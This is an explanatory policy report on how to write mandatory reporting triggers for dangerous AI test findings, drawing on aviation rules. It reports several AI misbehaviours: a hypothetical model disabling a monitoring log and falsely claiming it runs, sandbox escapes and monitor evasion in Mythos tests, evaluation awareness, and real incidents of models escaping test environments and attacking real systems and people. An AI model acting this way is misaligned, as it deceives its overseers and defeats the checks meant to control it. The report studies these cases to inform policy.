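# Triggers and standards for mandatory reporting of dangerous AI discoveries

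## What is a reporting trigger, and why are AI discoveries hard to write one for?

A mandatory reporting duty legally obliges a person or organisation to tell an authority about a dangerous event or discovery. Airlines, hospitals, drug makers and nuclear plants have worked under such duties for decades, but AI companies are newer to them. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, counted only four jurisdictions with a reporting mandate specific to general-purpose AI in November 2025 (China, the European Union, California and South Korea), and New York and Illinois have since added their own. Every such rule contains a trigger, meaning the set of facts that, once known, obliges someone to report. A trigger is much harder to write for a test result about what an AI system might do later than for a plane crash, which has clearly happened.

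Suppose a developer is testing a new model before release. In 4 of 800 test runs, the model switches off a log its operators use to monitor it, then tells them the log is running. A second team does 100 runs on different tasks and finds nothing. If the law requires a report of "deception" within 15 days, must the developer report?

A company lawyer could argue this either way. The model's statement was false, and it happened in four runs, not just one. But a false statement is usually deception only if the speaker meant to mislead, and perhaps the model had lost track of the log. The clean second test doesn't rule the behavior out. If the model does this in one run out of 200, and the runs are independent, 100 runs will come up clean about 61% of the time (0.995 to the power of 100). Meanwhile, nobody has been harmed, and nobody outside the company knows there is a question.

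### The six parts of a reporting duty

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats a reporting duty as a chain of four elements: an addressee, a trigger, a timeframe and a consequence for not reporting. It cites work by Gomez and colleagues for the point that the chain has an order, because a drafter has to decide what counts as reportable before writing a trigger that anyone can apply. For test results, it helps to divide the trigger further, giving six parts, since the developer with the odd log could be unsure about any of several questions. The EU's aviation law, *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), contains all six within a few articles.

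The aviation regulation puts the duty to report on people in specified roles, such as the pilot in command or the person who maintains the aircraft, and their organisations then pass the reports on. The AI laws put the duty on the developer, a company that relies on its staff to find out about anything it must report.

The next element is the reportable event, the occurrence or finding that a rule requires someone to report. The aviation regulation lists categories from fuel problems to structural defects, while the imaginary AI law lists only "deception". Vague wording can let companies avoid reporting. Wei and Heim recount that when US rules left it unclear which safety documents carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed or that the problems concerned safety, in one case before recalling cars for the same fault. Precise wording can also leave gaps. Some US states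 exempted encrypted data from their data-breach notices, and companies then didn't disclose breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this gap.

The evidence standard is how sure the reporter must be before the duty applies. In the aviation regulation, an occurrence in one of the categories is reportable if it "may represent a significant risk to aviation safety", so a pilot doesn't have to establish that the risk was significant. The imaginary AI law has no evidence standard. The developer could read it as covering suspected deception or only proven deception, and would have to report under the first reading but not the second.

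The time limit for reporting runs from the awareness date, which is when the law treats the reporter as knowing what happened. The aviation regulation allows 72 hours. A pilot usually becomes aware of an engine failure when the engine fails. For the log, the awareness date could be the day of the first strange run, the day an engineer read the transcripts, or the day the second team finished. These dates could easily be more than 15 days apart.

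The recipient is the body that gets the report, in this case a national aviation authority or the EU's aviation safety agency. The last part is what the recipient may do with the report. Under the aviation regulation, the sole objective of reporting is to prevent accidents, and expressly not to attribute blame or liability. Other reporting systems exist to hold companies accountable. Wei and Heim found few systems that do both, because people who expect a fine volunteer little information.

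This report describes reporting systems as mandatory, voluntary or confidential. In a mandatory system, failing to report can bring a civil or criminal penalty. In a voluntary system, people choose whether to report and generally face no formal consequence either way. In a confidential system, which may be mandatory or voluntary, only a few trusted people learn who the reporter was. A field can have several systems at once. European aviation, for example, has a voluntary channel alongside its mandatory one, and the voluntary channel accepts anything the reporter perceives as an actual or potential hazard.

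### Harm, near miss, hazard and discovery

Much of the disagreement over what AI developers should report is about how early in a chain of events the duty to report should begin. Harm is injury or damage that has already occurred. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, even if no event has resulted from it yet. A discovery is a finding that a system, such as an aircraft, a drug or an AI model, has or may have a hazard. Because a discovery is somebody's belief about the system, it can be wrong about whether the hazard exists.

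| | Aviation | Medicine | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | An aircraft overruns the runway and passengers break bones | A patient dies from a tenfold overdose | Criminals attack a company with a cyberweapon that a model wrote |
| Near miss | Two aircraft pass far too close and land safely | A nurse spots the tenfold dose before giving it | Self-driving cars run red lights and hit nobody |
| Hazard | A part in a whole fleet cracks earlier than its designers assumed | Two drugs with almost identical labels share a shelf | A model on public release can help users make a weapon |
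| Discovery | A fatigue test on the ground suggests that the part may crack early | A label review suggests that staff may confuse the two drugs | A test before release suggests that a model may be able to give such help |

The red-light case is real and involved Uber's cars. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton, Pittaras and colleagues, 2024) uses it to show what that public database accepts as a "near harm".

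The AI literature uses inconsistent terms for actual and potential harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental body whose definitions many governments borrow, reserves "AI incident" for actual harm in *Name it to tame it* and uses "AI hazard" for potentially harmful events, including near misses. The AI Incident Database calls potential harms "issues". The longer 2025 version of *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* separates a hazard from a "situation", which is a hazard in an environment where it can do damage. Under that scheme, a dangerous model is a hazard while it is confined to the laboratory and becomes a situation once the public can use it.

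The point on this scale at which a law requires reporting determines how much an authority learns. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. If AI incidents follow a similar pattern, which nobody knows yet, a rule limited to serious harm would miss nearly everything worth learning from. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that policy definitions, including those of the OECD and the EU's AI Act, mostly depend on harm that has already happened, though some broader ones include potential harm. The AI Incident Database had a similar difficulty early on. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) report in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* that two years after the database opened, its review queue had filled up with submissions that described a risk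 of harm but no event, and the editors proposed a second category for them.

### A trait is something people infer

Harm and near misses are events that leave traces, such as wreckage, a radar track or a patient's chart, so anyone who notices one has evidence to point to. These events do sometimes go unnoticed. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

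A dangerous trait is a capability or tendency that could lead to serious harm, whether or not it has yet done so. Philosophers call this kind of property a disposition. A wine glass is fragile even if it never breaks, and we can learn this by dropping similar glasses. Testers put a model in a scenario, watch what it does and infer how it would behave in scenarios nobody has tried. This inference can be wrong because a contrived scenario can draw out behaviour that would never occur in ordinary use, and a test that finds nothing dangerous may only mean that the tester did not find the right scenario.

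According to the longer version of Wei and Heim's paper, people can detect an incident by its effects, but a hazard that has not yet caused trouble turns up only through deliberate probing, such as red-teaming (testers acting as attackers) or model evaluations. Passengers can see that a plane has left the runway, but only the people who ran the 800 tests can see what happened with the log, so a duty to report it depends heavily on how the developer interprets its own data.

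One of the usual arguments for incident reporting is also weaker for discoveries. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) praises reporting because regulators can define incidents by the damage done and learn about new threats as they materialise, without having to list every danger in advance. That advantage disappears for discoveries because there is no damage to define them by. The drafter has to name the trait instead, which again means writing words like "deception" into a statute.

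### Three things a reporter can be unsure of

People often call evidence about AI risk "uncertain" without saying what the uncertainty is about, which matters a good deal for a reporting duty.

When a patient dies of liver failure three weeks after starting a new drug, the death is certain but its cause may not be. It could be the drug, a virus or years of drinking. Even if the drug was responsible, the doctor can't tell from one death whether it will do the same to one patient in a thousand or one in a million. Uncertainty can therefore concern whether an event happened, what caused it, or what it implies for future cases, and here only the first is clear.

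Reporting systems can accommodate uncertainty about the cause of an incident. In the European Commission's template for serious AI incidents, as Sidhu and colleagues describe it, reporters can first give a likely cause and leave the definitive root cause to the final report. The OECD's framework calls for much more causal detail from the outset. Some classifications of past AI incidents mark each suspected technical cause as "known" or "potential". All of these work because the reporter can say plainly what happened and fill in the rest later.

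The developer with the log has trouble at all three points. It may not know whether the model switched the log off or the logging software happened to crash. If the model did it, the cause could be something in its training, an oddly worded instruction, or a flaw in the test. The developer also may not know whether the model would do the same in real use. An airline can leave that last sort of question to its investigators, because the engine failure is reportable whatever they conclude about the rest of the fleet. The developer can't postpone it as easily, because calling a model deceptive already implies a claim about how it will behave in future. If the law makes deceptiveness reportable, the developer has to answer the most speculative of the three questions to decide whether a reportable event has occurred.

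### The circularity problem

A strict trigger is circular because it requires the developer to judge how serious a danger is before any report is due, when the point of a report is to get information to people who can make that judgement.

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) respond to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. They note that deception is notoriously hard to define, particularly if the definition depends on an AI agent's intentions. In many cases, the first observers don't have enough information to tell whether an incident was deception or whether it points to a greater risk to the public. Arnold and Llerena argue that the law should use reporting to produce that information. By contrast, under California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025), the state's form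 for reporting a critical safety incident must include the reasons the incident qualifies as one, although developers may amend a report later.

Chemicals regulation ran into a similar circle decades ago. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) told Congress in 2009 that, under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency had to demonstrate certain health or environmental risks before it could make companies test their existing chemicals further. The agency therefore needed evidence of risk to obtain more of it, and the GAO found that it did not routinely assess the roughly 80,000 industrial chemicals in use. Yet the threshold looks low on paper. The US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2024) describes it as a finding that a chemical "may present an unreasonable risk", together with a finding that the agency lacked sufficient data. A soft word like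 "may" doesn't break the circle by itself if the body that must make the finding has little evidence to base it on. Congress amended the act in 2016.

The parallel is loose, since that rule was about ordering tests, not reporting their results. The AI case should also be easier in one respect, because the environmental agency had to make the finding without the data, whereas an AI developer has the data and could run another 800 tests tomorrow. But if the developer has to report only once it has concluded that its model deceives people, its easiest course is to reach no conclusion, and two tests that disagree give it a respectable reason not to.

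## How reliably can dangerous traits in AI systems be measured?

How much the developer with the odd log would learn from more tests depends on whether the dangerous trait is a capability or a tendency. A capability is something a model can do when somebody tries to make it, such as breaking into a computer network. A tendency is something a model does without being asked, such as misleading its operators. One clear success is enough to prove a capability, but a handful of cases can't show how often a tendency appears or in what circumstances.

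### Testing what a model can do

Developers usually start with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that a computer can mark. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has one that contains 1,829 published software vulnerabilities. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them and Claude Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3%. But Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) cites a footnote in which Anthropic says the two models perform roughly equally on its other security tests.

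Expert red-teamers can find problems that nobody thought to put in a benchmark, because they don't work from a fixed list. They often report their results as the amount of effort they needed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, timed its experts looking for a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* puts the time at minutes for one generation of models and several hours for a later one. The experts could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested, so when testers fail to break a system, the result mostly shows how long they tried.

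Testers can also set one large, realistic task. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra obtained the administrator's encrypted password in all 12 attempts, according to УНІАН's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, which cites the *Guardian*. The fastest attempt took a little over five hours and cost about $50. These results establish that the model has the capability. It is less clear how the model would do against a real company, because the simulation had no cloud services, real users or security staff watching for intruders, and AISI tested a version without its cyber safeguards. AISI thinks the result is more likely to understate what models can do than to overstate it.

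Nobody can directly test whether an AI model helps people build biological weapons, so developers run uplift trials, which estimate how much better people do at a related task with the model's help. These trials traditionally use novices, as Anthropic's did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used expert teams, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within the allotted 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model therefore saves experts a lot of time on plans that probably wouldn't work, so inferring the weapons risk from these results takes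 some judgement.

### Why capability scores move

The largest source of error is how much effort and skill the testers apply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers used Claude Mythos 5 to look for 21 known bugs in four ways. When the model had only the source code, it found 11 bugs with one method, eight with another and none with the other two. When the researchers also told it which rule the software was supposed to follow, the method that had found eight bugs found all 21. A developer that had used only one of the two methods that found nothing could have honestly reported that its model couldn't find any of the bugs.

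Memory can instead inflate scores. The researchers asked each model about the same bugs without showing it any code. Opus 5 and later models recalled eight to ten of the ten bugs disclosed through 2024, but at most one of the eleven disclosed after that. When Mythos 5.2 reviewed the code, it found 15 of the 21 bugs, but only five of the nine that no model had recalled. The older bugs may also have been easier to find, but recall may account for some of the apparent skill on a benchmark of published vulnerabilities.

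Realistic tests are slow and expensive, so samples are often small. A model that succeeds only 78% of the time would still succeed in 12 trials out of 12 about one time in 20. That uncertainty hardly matters for a capability as alarming as this one, but it matters more when evaluators must judge from 16 participants whether a model's help is "significant".

Each of these errors affects positive and negative results unequally. If the model gets the password from its target, it has shown that it can, even if the testers made other mistakes. If it fails, the testers may have used the wrong method or stopped too early. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve AI companies' safety policies, found that seven of the companies commit to drawing out a model's full capabilities during testing, in an attempt to make negative results more reliable.

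### Testing what a model tends to do

To measure a model's tendency to misbehave, testers have to tempt it without telling it to misbehave. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test of this kind by Anthropic. Claude gets a routine task inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits which files and networks Claude can reach. The testers have weakened the sandbox and left something outside it that would help with the task. Some of the prompts stress urgency or ask for a thorough search, but none gives Claude permission to leave the sandbox (Infobae, *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan*, 2026).

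Before releasing Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a weakened sandbox, most of which could not be solved from inside it. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5.

Chance could easily produce the gap between 3.1% and 3.3%, which is about four scenarios in 1,800, but not the gap between 3.1% and 39%, which is more than 600. The figures therefore establish that Mythos 5 took the bait far more often than its successors did in these scenarios. They establish less than the sample size suggests, though. Anthropic's fuller account, published two weeks later, appears to cover the same test and describes over 1,700 scenarios built from only 26 sandboxes. A quirk in one sandbox could affect dozens of results at once.

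Anthropic acknowledges that the figures don't measure how often Claude would leave a sandbox in ordinary use. The company chose flaws that were easy to find, made some tasks impossible to finish honestly, and ran the models without the safeguards that customers get. The rates also depend heavily on instructions. According to Infobae, attempts to leave fell by between 68% and 96% when the researchers described the sandbox to the models and gave them six rules about it. It is therefore hard to give a single escape rate for a model, because each rate applies only to a particular set of instructions and kind of sandbox.

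The measured rate also depends on what the grader counts as misbehaviour. In the fuller account, four recent models, including Mythos 5.2, looked or tried to reach outside the sandbox in 21% to 32% of scenarios. They used what they found in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed in only 0.6% to 1.6%. Depending on the definition, a recent Claude model therefore misbehaves in about a quarter of scenarios, in 3% or in 1%. Two careful graders can also disagree about which readings are reasonable. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* describes a typical case in which the model finds a credential outside the sandbox and uses it, having concluded that its task permits this. One grader could call that a breach and another a misunderstanding.

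Reviewing what models have actually done avoids the artificial scenario, but the reviewer has to find the bad cases among a very large number of ordinary ones. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had got into other companies' systems during security tests. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the model to the real internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company found the three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but that this search missed a batch containing a fourth. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as bad. This is much stronger evidence that no comparable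 incidents were missed, but Anthropic had only the first search to rely on in July.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misaligned behaviour that uses simulated traffic from the company's own use of Codex, its coding tool. The closer a simulation is to real work, the weaker the objection that the test scenario is artificial.

### When the model suspects a test

All these methods rely on a model behaving in a test roughly as it would elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that somebody is probably testing it, undermines that assumption. The model may change its behavior during the test, much as a driver slows down on spotting a speed camera, and the results are then weak evidence of how it normally behaves.

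AISI's latest findings, published on December 2, 2026 in the post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, are about monitorability, the extent to which monitors can catch an AI system misbehaving. The monitor is usually another AI model that reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. In the technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

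*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes two AISI experiments. The first used maths problems to measure how much a model can work out without writing anything down. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas no earlier model had got beyond about six minutes. In the second, researchers told models to try to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of episodes in which the model refused to try, so undetected escapes come to about 16% of all episodes. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

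The researchers asked for the escapes, so this experiment measured a capability. In a different pre-release test, AISI found that in 96% of episodes Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was being evaluated. This doesn't show that the model believed it was being evaluated or behaved differently as a result. But it leaves very few episodes in which testers can be confident that they saw how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor.

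It is still unclear how much evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, changes its behaviour. Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2 used interpretability tools, which let an investigator read some of what is going on inside a model, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. In 43% of transcripts the score for evaluation awareness was 6 or higher, which is supposed to mean that the awareness shaped a real choice. But as cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on those choices.

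Suspecting a test might have made the models behave better or worse. In the sandbox test, according to Clubic, the four recent models suspected a test in 43% to 67% of scenarios and the two older ones in 29% and 36%. The more suspicious models also misbehaved less, and Anthropic doesn't know whether suspicion made them careful or training produced both traits. But *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026) reports that O’Rahilly said Claude seemed to keep to its limits better in other experiments when it took a situation to be real. If so, the tests would make Claude look worse than it is.

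In an accident in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the AISI security test it was taking. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in cases where, when asked directly, it said that the attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, and it means that evaluation awareness (a model's suspicion that it is being tested) weakens reassuring results much more than it weakens worrying ones.

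### How companies define a dangerous level

A test result leads to a decision only when someone compares it with a threshold. The large AI companies have set their own "capability thresholds", which are levels of ability at which a company promises stronger protections. Nine of the twelve policies covered in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* had them in December 2025. Several of these thresholds were meant to capture much the same danger, that a model could help relatively unskilled people make biological or chemical weapons.

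| Company and threshold | Who receives the help | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Significantly help them make or obtain such weapons and deploy them |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Give meaningful help towards a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with having no generative AI |
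| Microsoft, High | People of medium skill (or experts, for novel threats) | Give meaningful uplift in developing and delivering a threat |

The same trial result could put a model over one of these thresholds but not another. OpenAI compares the model with the tools of 2021 and Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI, while Anthropic names no baseline. Google DeepMind's threshold also depends on how much harm would follow, which uplift trials don't measure. The other three depend mostly on how "significantly" and "meaningful" are interpreted. Magic and xAI put more weight on numerical benchmark scores. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds by arguing that the science is still young and needs the flexibility.

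The thresholds also cover capabilities far better than tendencies. Only Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI listed misalignment or loss of control among the risks their policies covered. Anthropic now assesses misalignment, but its *Risk Report* (2026) does so through a long argument from separate claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. One limitation the company lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

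### When a company cannot rule a threshold out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections against theft of the model and against its use for weapons. Anthropic said it applied these protections because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold requiring them, though it had ruled this out for every earlier model. It had not concluded that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, and said it would keep studying the question.

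In November 2026, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, the second of its thresholds for biological threats, even though the model had saved expert teams more time in a trial than Opus 5.5 had. Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews these documents closely, agreed with the decision but complained that nobody outside the company knows what result would have changed it.

The difference is defensible. In 2025 the next set of protections was ready to use, and applying it unnecessarily had fairly minor drawbacks. By November 2026 the version open to all users already had strong biology safeguards, so the answer mattered less. But the two cases show that inconclusive evidence doesn't determine what to do. The company decides whether to treat a threshold as crossed when in doubt, and it can decide differently for each threshold.

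Outsiders can also interpret the same evidence differently from developers. Mowshowitz objected to Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. Days earlier, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that AI was speeding up such research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3.

Companies sometimes declare that a model has crossed a danger threshold on incomplete evidence. In November 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the top level in its framework, even though no model had beaten a fully protected target in an outside firm's tests and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI then tightened the model's default limits on risky requests and accepted that this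 would hinder some legitimate security research.

### Which traits have stable tests

Tests of hacking skills give the most consistent results. A computer can check whether the model broke in, other testers can repeat the run, and reviewers will rarely disagree about the result. AISI's measure of how much a model can work out without writing down its reasoning has similar advantages, since a maths answer is right or wrong. In both cases, a positive result is strong evidence that the model has the ability, but the strength of a negative result depends on how hard the testers tried to draw the ability out.

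Measurements of help with biological weapons and of the automation of AI research fall in the middle for reliability. Developers have repeatable ways to study both, and the results change as models improve. But the trials are small and measure a stand-in for the real danger, and the estimates are wide, as METR's range of 1.9 to 3 shows. A developer can say with some confidence that a new model helps more than the last one, but whether it helps "significantly" remains a judgement. Most "cannot rule out" decisions will probably continue to arise from that judgement.

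There are no stable tests for deception, evading control or hidden aims. Comparisons between models on identical scenarios are fairly reliable, so Anthropic can say that Mythos 5 did what the scenarios tempted it to do about twelve times as often as Mythos 5.2. The rates themselves change with the instructions, the grader's definition and possibly whether the model suspects a test. A regulator would need an error rate for the finding that a model "is deceptive" to calculate a reporting threshold, and nobody can provide one yet. The developer with the log can state exactly what happened in its four runs, how it set them up and whether the model mentioned a test, but it has no accepted method for deciding from this whether the statute's term applies.

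## How does aviation decide what must be reported, and how quickly?

Aviation regulators publish lists of reportable events that a pilot or mechanic can recognise on the spot, so people rarely have to judge how dangerous an event was before reporting it. Specialists assess how serious each event was after the report arrives. Manufacturers, however, decide for themselves whether a design flaw is serious enough to report, and this went badly wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX.

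### Accident, serious incident, incident

The basic terms come from Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation. The annex, maintained by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has three tiers (Godley, 2020). In an accident, somebody dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft suffers major damage or disappears. An incident is any other occurrence in the operation of an aircraft that affects or could affect safety. A serious incident is one in which the circumstances indicate "a high probability of an accident". According to a note in the annex, an accident and a serious incident differ only in the result.

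Nobody can calculate the probability of an accident that didn't happen, so investigators need another way to apply the phrase. *Definition of 'Serious Incident' as Prescribed in Annex 13* (Code, 2003) quotes an older version of the annex, which defined a serious incident as one where "an accident nearly occurred". That wording is hardly easier to apply. Hong Kong's accident investigator, the AAIA, now asks whether the event could credibly have become an accident and, if so, what was left to prevent it. It ignores the defences that failed and counts only those that worked or were still in place.

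Suppose a controller clears an airliner to take off while another is crossing the runway. The event is an incident if the controller notices within seconds and both crews are watching and have room to stop, because several defences against a collision remain. It is a serious incident if the crew taking off sees the other aircraft only at the last moment and narrowly misses it, because almost no defences remain.

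The AAIA also lists 20 examples of likely serious incidents, based on those in the annex. They include near collisions that needed an avoiding manoeuvre, landings on the wrong runway, and cabin fires that the crew put out. The list is more useful in practice than the general definition, because it is much easier to tell whether there was a fire than whether an accident was highly probable. But the list is only a guide, and the AAIA can still classify a listed event as an ordinary incident if effective defences remained.

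That leaves countries a lot of discretion, and they seem to have used it. An Australian paper submitted to ICAO in 2022 argues that some serious incidents go uninvestigated because each country decides what qualifies, and Godley notes that ICAO had seen fewer investigations than it expected. This discretion has a limited effect on reporting, because the tiers mainly determine what gets investigated and the rules for when an airline must report are more concrete.

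### The American list

In the United States, an aircraft's operator must "immediately" notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, of an accident or any of a dozen or so listed events. These include a fire in flight, a failure of the flight controls, a mid-air collision, and a crew member too ill to do their job. The rule is Part 830 of the federal transport regulations, published in the eCFR as *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft*.

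Where a term could be disputed, Part 830 usually sets a measurable test. An injury is serious if it requires more than 48 hours in hospital, starting within seven days of the injury, or if it breaks a bone (except for simple fractures of fingers, toes or the nose). Damage to other people's property is reportable above $25,000. A cockpit display failure is reportable if more than half of the displays lose all their information, but not if they only flicker. The definition of substantial damage to an aircraft excludes dented skin and the failure of a single engine.

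These cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, since a passenger who leaves hospital after 47 hours may be as badly hurt as one who leaves after 49. But they mean that two airlines with the same facts should nearly always reach the same answer, and they leave little room for argument from an airline that would prefer to keep quiet. One drawback is that the deciding fact can arrive late. If a hospital keeps a passenger in for observation after severe turbulence, the airline may not know for two days whether it has had an accident, even though notice of an accident is due immediately.

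Part 830 still requires some judgement. When a cockpit system warns the crew to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, the event is reportable only if obeying the warning was necessary to avert a substantial risk of collision, and somebody has to decide whether it was.

The first notice can be short. The operator gives the aircraft's identity, position and number of casualties if it has them, and describes what happened as far as anyone knows. The operator files a written report within 10 days of an accident, but after a listed incident it files one only if the NTSB asks. Until the NTSB takes over, the operator must preserve the wreckage and all records, so the evidence remains available even if the first notice has little detail.

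### The European lists and time limits

EU law covers many more events. Regulation 376/2014 sets broad categories, and Regulation 2015/1018 turns them into detailed lists for pilots, designers, mechanics, controllers and airport staff. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, compiles both regulations and official guidance in *Easy Access Rules for Occurrence Reporting* (2022). The pilot of a large aircraft must report any rejected take-off, hard landing, smoke or fumes, or activation of the stall warning.

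Pilots have to report rejected take-offs, even though most are harmless, because regulators have already listed them as events that may represent a significant risk. A pilot only has to know that one happened and doesn't have to judge how dangerous it was.

Other entries do depend on the reporter's opinion. If a pilot misreads what the autopilot is doing, the event is reportable only if it endangered somebody or could have. According to EASA's guidance, a pilot who judged that there was no danger has probably not broken the law by staying silent. But EASA expects pilots to report an event if they suspect it is reportable but can't be certain.

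EASA's *Guidance on Reporting System Compliance with Regulation (EU) 376/2014* also narrows what it means to be aware of an event. A pilot who was directly involved must report it, while one who overheard it on the radio may report it voluntarily. If software that analyses flight recordings picks up an event that the crew missed, the time limit starts when the person responsible for the analysis detects it. This means there is no time limit for reporting events in data that nobody has looked at, a gap that would also matter for AI test logs.

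The individual has up to 72 hours to tell the employer, and the employer then has up to 72 hours to tell the authority, so a report can take six days and still be on time. EASA's *AMC 20-8A Occurrence reporting* (2020) calls for a faster response to the worst events. If an engine breaks apart and damages the main structure of the aircraft, for example, the company should immediately tell the authority whatever it knows, then send the formal report within 72 hours.

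The company then analyses what happened. If it finds an actual or potential safety risk, the EU regulation requires preliminary results within 30 days of the individual's report and, in principle, final results within three months. EASA accepts that a complex investigation may take longer and warns that rushing it could harm safety. A company can enter "unknown" in a required field and complete it later, so missing facts don't justify a late first report.

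### Rating the risk after the report arrives

Every report eventually gets a risk rating. The company proposes one, which can be preliminary, and the authority reviews it, changes it if necessary and endorses it under a common European scheme. The rating comes after the report, so an airline can't hold back a listed event because it expects a low rating.

The scheme rates an event by the accident it could have caused rather than by its actual outcome. An analyst identifies the worst likely accident and gives it a letter for severity, up to X for one that could kill more than 100 people. The analyst then assesses how close the event came to that accident, using eight kinds of safety barrier, each with a weight from 1 to 5. The analyst adds the weights of the barrier that stopped the accident and any that remained behind it, and converts the total into a number from 9 (many barriers left) to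 0 (none).

If two full airliners are on course to collide and a cockpit warning prompts the crews to turn in time, the warning system contributes 3 points. The two remaining barriers, a last-moment recovery by the pilots and luck, contribute 1 point each. The total of 5 converts to a barrier score of 3, so the event rates X3, an "elevated" risk. If the warning fails and a pilot swerves at the last moment, only 2 points remain and the event rates X1, a "high" risk. The scheme gives each rating a numerical value so that analysts can add up many events. X3 is worth 1,000 and X1 is worth 100,000, so the second event counts a hundred times as much as the first, although nobody is hurt in either.

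Analysts often have to rate events on incomplete evidence, so the scheme lets them record whether they know or only assume that a barrier held, or leave the whole event in a column for pending assessments. They can also decide that the event had no implications for safety. Even then, EASA advises keeping any report that the sender thought reportable, because its significance may become obvious only later. Someone who sends a false alarm usually loses little more than the time spent filling in the form.

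### The manufacturer's own determination

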